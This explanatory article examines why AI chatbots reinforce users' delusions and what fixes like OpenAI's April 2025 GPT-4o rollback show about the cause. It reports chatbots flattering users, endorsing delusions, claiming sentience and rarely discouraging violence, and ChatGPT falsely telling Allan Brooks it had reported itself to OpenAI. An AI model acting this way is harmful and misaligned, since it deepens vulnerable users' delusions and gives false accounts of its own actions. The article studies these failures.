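# Developer fixes for chatbot reinforcement of delusions, and what their effects say about the cause

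## What is delusion reinforcement, and what might cause it?

Delusion reinforcement occurs when an AI chatbot treats a user's delusional belief as true or adds to it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. In 2025 the press began to report on users who, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, were convinced that they had found a new branch of mathematics or woken a conscious machine. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers a month later to demand safeguards. Developers had already begun to change their models, and the effects of those changes may help show what caused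 the behaviour. Models may have learned it from human writing, or later training may have rewarded them for pleasing people.

### Delusions, and what a chatbot can do with them

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. *Psychosis*, a guide from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), adds that other members of the person's culture would not ordinarily accept the belief, so a widely shared religious conviction does not count. Psychosis is a set of symptoms in which someone loses some contact with reality, typically through delusions and hallucinations (seeing or hearing what others do not). *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop it each year. Possible causes include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression,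 some drugs and lack of sleep. Mania, the high phase of bipolar disorder, involves abnormally raised or irritable mood and high energy, with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and inflated confidence. Mania can occur without psychosis, but severe mania often brings delusions of grandeur, and its early signs can look like enthusiasm about a project in a chat.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing, flattering them or giving way under pushback. It often appears in the same reply as delusion reinforcement, but the two are different. Suppose a user writes that the number plates on her street have begun to spell out instructions, and asks what today's plates mean. If a chatbot praises her eye for patterns and says nothing about the plates, it is being sycophantic. A chatbot that answers in a flat tone that the two sevens probably mean she should wait until Thursday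 reinforces the delusion without flattering her, because it accepts that the plates carry messages and supplies a new one. A reply that explains how plates get their numbers and asks how she has been sleeping does neither.

Psychiatrists who write about how chatbots reinforce delusions tend to list sycophancy as one of several possible factors. A paper covered in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds two others, the chatbot's mirroring of the user's way of speaking and its highly personalised replies. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with sycophancy and with the false statements that models sometimes produce. Both accounts are still hypotheses.

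The popular term "AI psychosis" is disputed. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, calls it a media label. He expected a wave of patients when the news stories appeared, but it never came. Torous distinguishes four roles a chatbot can play. It can trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it (catalyst), worsen an existing illness (amplifier), build a story with the user that leads towards risky action (co-author), or become the subject of the delusion (object). He thinks true catalyst cases are very rare.

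Catalyst cases are also hard to prove. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no earlier mania or psychosis. Her case resembles a catalyst case, but she had just gone 36 hours short of sleep and was taking a stimulant. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual and one a test with simulated users. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without implying a diagnosis. The dispute matters less for a study of developers' fixes, because researchers can score what a chatbot writes without knowing whether it made anyone ill.

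### What real conversations look like

A Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues took this approach. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team asked for chat logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports such users. Nineteen people supplied usable logs, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples from all the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the rest.

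Averaged over participants, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages and the users in 15.5% of theirs, though chatbot messages are usually longer and so have more room for an endorsement. In 21.2% of messages the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5% it found grand significance in the user or the user's ideas. Some mark of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to the results section, and more than 80% according to the introduction. Both figures may overstate sycophancy, because one of the codes covers restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Romantic interest from either side was associated with conversations that lasted more than twice as long afterwards. Users voiced suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. They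 voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages, and it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time.

The researchers checked 560 of the model's automatic judgments by hand, and the human majority agreed with 77.9% of them. Half of the 560 were chosen at random, and in that half the humans confirmed only 19 of the 49 matches the model had marked. The model's counts are therefore probably too high, especially for the vaguer codes. People confirmed 4 of 13 matches for grand significance, compared with 9 of 12 for endorsing a delusion.

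The sample limits the study more than the scoring does. The participants selected themselves, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the rates describe conversations that had already gone wrong and can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told Futurism that the group had received 350 cases, so the study's 19 participants are a small number even among people who report harm. The researchers had no comparison group or medical records. One person supplied nearly a third of the messages. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model at the centre of many press reports. Every participant was using a finished product, so the logs alone cannot show which part of its development went wrong.

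### How an assistant is made

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of training stages that most developers now follow. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

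Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. Developers collect prompts paired with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies. OpenAI says in its May 2025 post *Expanding on sycophancy* that humans or existing models write these examples.

Preference training comes next. People look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, chosen so that

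P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, y′)*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

When two replies have equal scores, each is preferred half the time, and a reply that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely while keeping the assistant close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use other reward signals, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and OpenAI combines signals from various sources.

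All training after pretraining is called post-training, and developers repeat it. According to OpenAI's post, the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, so logs labelled "GPT-4o" can come from models that behave differently. The chatbot product adds other parts to the trained model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions that the user normally does not see, a memory feature may bring in earlier conversations, and routing may send a message to a different model. These parts change what the chatbot writes without changing what the model has learned.

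### The rival explanations

The reward-based explanation starts from an ordinary fact about people, that they like to hear they are right. If raters favour replies that accept their premises, the reward model learns that agreement is good, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Ideal training of this kind yields a model that gives reply *y* with probability

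π_β(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r(x, y)*) / *Z*,

where π₀ is the model before this stage, β measures how hard training pushes, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when agreeing replies carry a larger average weight e^(β*r*) than correcting ones. Say the model agrees with such a belief 20% of the time to begin with, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. With β = 1 the share of agreement climbs to about 40%, and with β = 3 to about 83%. In their experiments Shapira and colleagues found that rewards tilted towards agreement were common and moved behaviour in every configuration they tried.

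Delusions seem to be a hard case for such a system, because the users who most want agreement also most need to hear something else. A well-known episode also supports the explanation. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after users complained of flattery.

On the pretraining-based explanation, a model can reinforce delusions without being trained to please users. Human writing mostly goes along with its own premises. A ghost story does not stop to ask whether ghosts exist, and a post on a forum for believers is usually answered by another believer. To predict text well, a model has to learn this pattern and infer from the text so far what kind of writer would come next. The most likely continuation of a conversation about messages in number plates therefore contains more messages. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues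 (2026) found that every base model they measured deferred to claims in the prompt, but that giving way when a user objects was largely absent until post-training. The two explanations could each be right about a different behaviour.

The claim that reward causes delusion reinforcement can also mean two things. The strong version is that reward created the behaviour, and that without it the model would never, or hardly ever, reinforce delusions. The weaker version is that the behaviour was already there and reward failed to suppress it, because raters and reward models did not mark it down. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic took something like the weaker view of sycophancy in 2022. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes their statement that RLHF "does not train away sycophancy" and may reward models for keeping it. The line between the two versions is blurred because, in the formula above,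 reward reweights replies that the model could already give. If agreement began at one reply in 10,000, the same one-point advantage with β = 1 would raise it to fewer than three in 10,000. A large effect therefore needs either a fair amount of agreement to start with or a reward advantage that is very large relative to β. Shapira and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, in which reward amplifies existing behaviour.

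A third candidate is imitation during SFT. The people who write example replies are trying to be helpful and polite, so they usually accept the user's premise. Presumably, few of the prompts come from someone who is losing touch with reality. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn that assistants go along with what users say. This differs from the reward-based explanation because no reward is involved, and from a general habit of human text because a developer chose the examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that responsibility therefore shifts from users' preferences to developers' choice of data. However, when an existing model writes the examples, that model has often been through preference training itself, so the new model can learn by imitation what the older one learned from rewards.

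Experiments can separate the effects of imitation and preference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model only to imitate the preferred replies in a preference dataset increased its sycophancy less than half as much as training it on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies.

### What each explanation predicts

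| Explanation | Base model | Later training stages | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward created the behaviour | Little or no delusion reinforcement | A jump at preference training or reinforcement learning, larger the more the reward favours agreement | Growth only as the user's wishes become plainer |
| Pretraining supplied it and reward failed to suppress it | Clear delusion reinforcement | Little change until a developer penalises it | Growth as delusional text fills the context |
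| SFT examples taught it | Little | A jump at SFT, before any preference training | No growth of its own, since most examples are short |

The amplification hypothesis predicts that the base model already shows some of the behaviour and that preference training increases it. The predictions in the base-model column are also harder to check than they look, because a base model has not yet been trained as an assistant, so a researcher has to write the test as a transcript for it to continue.

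The explanations come closest to real cases in long conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the logs of 19 such users, predicting from earlier messages whether the next one would endorse a delusion. A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but more than half of that effect had gone by the chatbot's following reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect that lasted longer, with a half-life of about two and a half replies, so their influence accumulated. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply, while the user's messages raised those odds by about a quarter.

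Mehta and colleagues contrast this self-consistency with sycophancy, and it looks more like a program continuing a text than one producing whatever users approve of. However, the evidence is correlational, and a subject that both sides kept returning to could produce a similar pattern. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) supports the same reading. It replayed real logs to a newer model, GPT-5.4, and found that each 100 extra messages of earlier conversation raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, with no clear effect on sycophancy. The reward-based explanation could still hold, at least in its weaker form, because if developers mostly scored short exchanges, reward could not have corrected what happens after the thousandth message.

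## What can a successful fix reveal about a cause?

If a chatbot stops reinforcing delusions after its developer changes the rewards used in training, the old rewards seem to have been the cause. Doctors call this kind of inference reasoning *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from the things that help". It can lead to the conclusion that an illness was caused by a lack of whatever the treatment supplies. Aspirin is the standard counterexample, because the fact that it relieves headaches does not prove that they come from too little aspirin in the brain (Lacasse and Leo, 2005, *Serotonin and Depression*).

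### How the inference misled people about depression

Lacasse and Leo wrote about selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), antidepressants that slow nerve cells' reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger. Joseph Schildkraut had proposed in 1965 that depression reflects low levels of a related chemical, norepinephrine, and later researchers turned to serotonin. They never found direct evidence of a shortage. Experiments that depleted people's serotonin gave inconsistent results, and large doses of L-tryptophan, which greatly increase brain serotonin, did not relieve depression. Supporters of the serotonin theory often cited the drugs' success instead, and advertisers told patients that sertraline, an SSRI, worked to correct a chemical imbalance.

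Other treatments should have raised doubts about this reasoning. In trials that Lacasse and Leo cite, bupropion and reboxetine worked as well as SSRIs although neither affects serotonin much, and exercise worked as well as sertraline. Even so, surveys cited in *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 review by Moncrieff and colleagues, suggest that at least 80% of the public think a chemical imbalance is the established cause of depression. The review also gives other ways antidepressants might work, such as an amplified placebo effect or a general blunting of emotion.

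Psychiatrists still argue about the theory. A 2023 reply to the review, *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, maintains that good evidence supports antidepressants and that their success could lend the theory some support. But it also accepts that raising serotonin could help treat depression without being a clue to its cause.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer a cause from the effects of treatment. Suppose a patient's chest pain does not respond to nitrates, the usual remedy for angina, but goes away after an antacid. Heartburn is now the better guess, because angina would probably have responded to the nitrates and not to the antacid. The treatments help with the diagnosis because the two explanations predict different results.

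### Removing a cause and pushing against it

A developer can try to fix a behaviour by removing a suspected cause or by adding a counter-pressure. If thumbs-up ratings from users seem to have taught a model to agree with delusions, the developer can stop training on those ratings, or keep them and add a penalty for agreeing with delusions.

The penalty can work wherever the behaviour came from. In the formula for ideal reward training, taking *c* points from every agreeing reply multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−β*c*). If a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, a two-point penalty with β = 1 reduces that to about 8%. The calculation uses only the starting rate, the penalty and β, so the result is the same whether the model learned the habit from ghost stories or from an earlier round of badly chosen rewards.

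Experiments on toxic language show that preference training can reduce a behaviour that came from pretraining. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small language model that had learned insults and obscenities from its pretraining text, without any reward training. They used DPO, a form of preference training, to make the model favour the harmless option in 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The components that promoted toxic words had barely changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could easily reactivate them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a study of four models, argues that this explanation of the drop is incomplete because it assumes that a few neurons hold the toxicity.

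Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, controlled the cause as well as the fix. They pretrained copies of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, up to a quarter of the total. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. The team then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activations during generation. With steering, the models trained on more 4chan text produced less toxic output, up to a point. Li and colleagues think the extra exposure gave these models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to target. A later fix can therefore work better when pretraining contributed more to the problem. Nobody has shown the same for delusion reinforcement, and both teams used models far smaller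 than a commercial chatbot, but a penalty that works is clearly compatible with a pretraining origin.

Removing a suspected cause is more informative, and drug-safety specialists have rules for judging the result. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, call it a positive de-challenge when a side effect stops after the patient stops taking the drug. They give more weight to a positive re-challenge, in which the effect returns when the patient takes the drug again, because some conditions come and go on their own. They also warn that nobody can judge a de-challenge accurately if the patient also received a corrective treatment.

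According to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire for judging side effects, gives one point if the reaction improves when the drug is stopped and two if it reappears when the drug is resumed. It also gives one point if the reaction improves after a "specific antagonist" is given. Naloxone, for example, reverses the effects of opioids, so a patient who wakes up after receiving it had probably taken one. A fix that counteracts a cause without removing it can therefore identify that cause, if it works against that cause alone. A penalty for delusional replies is not specific in this way, because it acts on the reply whatever caused the model to produce it.

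### An example with numbers

The difference is easier to see with probabilities. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer starts out undecided, giving the reward-based and pretraining-based explanations a 50% chance each. A developer then adds a penalty, which has a 0.9 chance of working if reward caused the behaviour and a 0.8 chance if pretraining did. If it works, Bayes' rule gives

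P(reward | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Suppose instead that the developer removes one reward. Under the reward-based explanation, the fix again has a 0.9 chance of working. Under the pretraining-based explanation, the chance is only 0.2, mostly to allow for coincidence and other changes made at the same time.

| Change | Chance of working if reward is the cause | Chance of working if pretraining is the cause | Belief in reward after success | Belief in reward after failure |
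|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a penalty | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Remove one reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

Both changes were equally likely to work if the reward-based explanation is right, so the gap between 53% and 82% comes entirely from how likely each was to work if it is wrong. Anyone who infers a cause from a fix has to defend their estimate of that second probability, which is the easier one to forget. It would take thirteen independent successful penalties to raise the observer's confidence as much as one successful removal, and fixes to similar models by the same company are hardly independent.

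The example is too simple in at least two ways. First, it leaves out imitation during SFT as a possible cause. If imitation is initially as likely as each of the other two explanations, and removing the reward would also have a 0.2 chance of working if imitation were the cause, then a successful removal raises the probability that reward is the cause to only 69%. Second, the example treats success as all or nothing. If reward amplified a habit learned in pretraining, removing the reward should only return the behaviour to its earlier level, so the amount that remains matters as much as the drop.

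### Sorting the fixes

Developers have used five main kinds of fix, and only a rollback removes anything that might have caused the behaviour.

| Fix | What the developer changes | Kind of test | What success says about origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Withdraws an update and restores the earlier version | Removal of several things at once | Something in the update increased the behaviour |
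| Added penalty | Scores unwanted replies lower during training | Counter-pressure | Very little |
| Targeted examples | Trains the model on good replies to difficult messages | Counter-pressure | Very little |
| System prompt | Adds standing instructions | Counter-pressure without retraining | Very little, though it shows that the model could already reply differently |
| Routing | Sends the conversation to another model | Replacement | Nothing about the first model |

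Even a rollback can show only what an update added, not where the restored version's behaviour came from. OpenAI believes that the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the rollback partly restored that check, and the tendency it was holding back must have had some other source, possibly another reward.

Removing bad example replies and retraining the model would directly test whether those replies taught it to go along with delusions. Adding targeted examples of good replies would not, because a model can learn from them regardless of what it learned before. Routing conversations to another model could also be informative, but only if outsiders knew exactly how the two models' training differed.

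### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if other things change along with the suspected cause. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew combined several changes, including a reward based on users' ratings, a different use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also altered the system prompt the night before it began the rollback, which is the kind of corrective treatment that Hammad and colleagues warn about. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company at the same time promised further changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, so the model's behaviour in later months cannot be credited to the rollback alone.

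Tests built from a model's past failures are a sensible way to find weaknesses, but they can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI says in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the safety report published with the model, that it built its mental health tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing any prompt. If a developer gives it 1,000 prompts and keeps the 300 or so that it fails, the same model will pass about 70% of them on a second attempt without any fix. Running the old model again on the finished test removes this effect, but the test will still concentrate on the old model's weak points and may miss new ones.

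The grader may also have learned from the same guidelines as the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to good and bad replies, which the company uses to train the model and track its performance. A higher score then shows that the model follows the guides more closely. Whether it reinforces fewer delusions depends on how well the guides capture the problem. Human raters provide another check, but the clinicians who rated replies came from the same pool as those who wrote the ideal replies.

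Finally, the base model may have changed. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were developed separately. If GPT-5 began from a different base model, its pretraining, and not only new rewards, could account for some of the improvement. Outsiders often cannot check this, because companies sometimes update models without announcing it.

### What "preventable" means

Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in psychology at the City University of New York, told Futurism that delusion reinforcement is a "preventable alignment failure" and "not an inherent property of the technology". Nicholls bases this claim on an experiment reported in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), in which three of five chatbots went along with a simulated user's delusions and two mostly resisted. Nicholls argues that if some companies can build chatbots that mostly resist delusions, the whole industry should be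 able to, and that a company whose model does badly has fallen short of what others have already done.

This seems right as an argument about what developers can achieve. Two models that resist reinforcing delusions are enough to refute the idea that every chatbot pretrained on human text or trained on human preferences must reinforce them, since both models presumably went through both kinds of training. If a company could have prevented the behaviour, its responsibility does not depend on where the behaviour came from.

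Safer models provide almost no evidence about whether reward or pretraining caused the behaviour, because we would expect to see them in either case. The companies behind them may have chosen better rewards, or they may have trained away a behaviour that came from pretraining while their competitors did not. Nicholls attributes the gap between models to "specific engineering and alignment choices", which could mean choosing a reward that causes the problem or neglecting the training that would remove it.

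Some of the mechanisms that Nicholls and colleagues propose begin in pretraining. For example, a model may treat a user's report of something sinister in the mirror as the opening of a horror story. The researchers suspect that the safer models resist reinforcing delusions because their developers trained them towards stable values rather than against a list of forbidden cases. Their experiment cannot test this, because the five products came from four companies and differ in too many other ways.

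They tested the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024, eleven months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. It flattered the user only mildly, but it already accepted delusional claims and went further as the conversation grew longer. The rewards added in April 2025 therefore cannot have created the behaviour. Earlier rewards might have, because OpenAI had post-trained the 2024 model too.

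## What did withdrawing the April 2025 GPT-4o update show?

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update is good evidence that post-training can make a model more sycophantic. It is much weaker evidence about delusions, because people were developing them while talking with ChatGPT both before the update and after the rollback.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began to release the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions and that staff called the winner HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. One user pitched a cafe serving soggy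 cereal as a joke, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which the chatbot applauded acute psychotic episodes.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who doubted that prompting alone would be enough because fine-tuning builds sycophancy into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version, GG, which it had released in late March. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

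### How the update got through testing

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update added these ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for replies that users liked. OpenAI had a sensible reason for this, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records only how someone felt about one reply when they read it, and a person with a grand theory may well give one to a reply that praises it. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

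Several rounds of testing failed to stop the release. Scores on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI judged this trial partly by thumbs ratings, stated preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win approval could pass it.

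Some staff noticed a problem before the launch. OpenAI says that a few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway because it had done well in the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

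The trial somewhat supports the reward-based explanation, because users of a real product preferred a version that the public soon found sycophantic. But OpenAI had also tried to improve the candidates' science, coding and memory, so users may have liked HH for other reasons.

### What OpenAI blamed

In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy "in check", and that the new signal from users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

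Weakening a restraint and adding a push can have the same visible effect, but they imply different origins for the behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time before reinforcement learning. The primary reward subtracts two points from each agreeing reply, and users' ratings add one. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, agreeing changes a reply's score by −2(1 − *w*) + *w* points. With β = 1, the formula for ideal reward training gives the following results.

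| Share of reward from users' ratings | Effect of agreeing on the score | How often the model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | 50% |

When ratings make up half of the reward, agreement more than triples, even though the total reward still penalizes it. Users would see a sudden increase in flattery, and the developer would be right to attribute it to the ratings. But the ratings would only have reduced how much training suppressed a habit the model already had. When ratings make up 80% of the reward, the reward pushes agreement above its starting level. Distinguishing these cases requires the rate of agreement before reinforcement learning, which OpenAI has not published.

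OpenAI's phrase "in check" suggests that the update weakened a restraint on sycophancy. The sycophancy itself could have come from human-written text, another reward or the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning.

Experiments on open models show that post-training can greatly change sycophancy while leaving the internal components behind it mostly intact. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that share the same pretrained weights. The version with newer post-training was about ten times less sycophantic, but the share of internal components involved in both sycophancy and lying barely changed. In a smaller pair, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, preference training increased sycophancy 3.6-fold, and again the relative importance of the components stayed almost the same. GPT-4o may work similarly, though outsiders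 cannot inspect its weights to check.

*M-CARE* (2026), which presents AI misbehaviour as clinical case reports, instead argues that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before April and that the update introduced the condition. But this case report relies on OpenAI's public statements, and Altman's comments suggest otherwise. He wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI went back to GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

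### Why the rollback is an imperfect test

The rollback comes nearer than any other fix to removing a suspected cause, because it took away a ratings-based reward that had plausibly increased sycophancy. But it also undid changes to memory and data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company could have isolated the effect of the ratings reward by training a version of the update without it, but it has published no such comparison. It also never brought the update back to see whether the flattery returned, which would have been the equivalent of a drug-safety re-challenge.

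OpenAI published no rate of delusion reinforcement for either version. It said the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, among other effects, but did not mention delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the update endorsed delusional statements, and the model's applause for psychotic episodes supports this. But nobody can tell how much of this behaviour was new without testing the previous version on the same prompts.

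Outsiders can no longer gather the missing evidence themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most recent snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, before both GG and HH, and that the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Delusions before the update

The dates of reported cases also count against the narrow claim that April's ratings reward caused the delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. GG came out at the end of that month, so some of these people had probably been talking to a still older version.

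*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from Reddit. Its author looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, for users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot. The author found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a surge at the start of April, and therefore blames the update of 27 March, evidently GG, more than the one OpenAI withdrew. This is one person's informal search of public posts, and a new fashion for posting about such experiences could explain part of the surge. But people usually post after an experience has begun, so the conversations probably started even earlier.

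Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe in April that he had made contact with a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had murdered it. Police shot and killed him on 25 April after he reportedly charged at them with a knife, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly…* (Nolan, 2025). The rollout of HH finished that day, and his beliefs had almost certainly formed before it started. OpenAI had tried HH on a small number of users before release, so a few early cases could have involved it, but a small trial is unlikely to explain the emails in March.

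*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of medical records, found a high number of cases after GPT-4o's release. That release was in May 2024, 11 months before the April 2025 update, so the finding does not establish whether cases rose with the update. The study's design also cannot establish causation.

### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case began a week after the rollback, when Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what followed. Within 36 messages, the chatbot told Brooks he had "pierced the veil". It later persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. He repeatedly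 asked whether he was delusional, and it told him he was not.

When Brooks first described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, it replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked, in more neutral terms, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. The wording of the question and the fresh context probably caused much of the change. The pretraining-based explanation would predict this, although a model trained to please people might also adjust its answers to how excited they sound.

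Brooks then carried messages between the two chatbots. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, but eventually agreed that it was false and apologised. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it said it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission, asked the company about this. He explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review. It was still telling Brooks what he wanted to hear, which by then was an admission of fault.

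Adler read more than a million words of the exchange and ran automatic classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The classifiers marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% as flattering him for being unique. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had developed these classifiers for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public.

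These counts show that ChatGPT could still be extremely sycophantic after the rollback. They cannot show whether it had become less sycophantic, because Adler had no matching conversation with HH and chose the conversation he analyzed because it had gone badly. The classifiers measured agreement and flattery, not whether a reply treated a false belief as true, so the quoted messages are better evidence of whether replies did this than the percentages are.

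Memory is another possible factor. In April OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to draw on a user's past chats, and Brooks had used ChatGPT for years. OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Other users who suffered delusional spirals have also blamed the feature, according to Futurism's *Mirror Mirror*. If memory did contribute, restoring an older model would not have solved the problem. Adler told Nolan that the causes were probably a complicated mix of product design, the models' own tendencies, the ways some people use chatbots and the support companies provide.

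### Earlier training on approval

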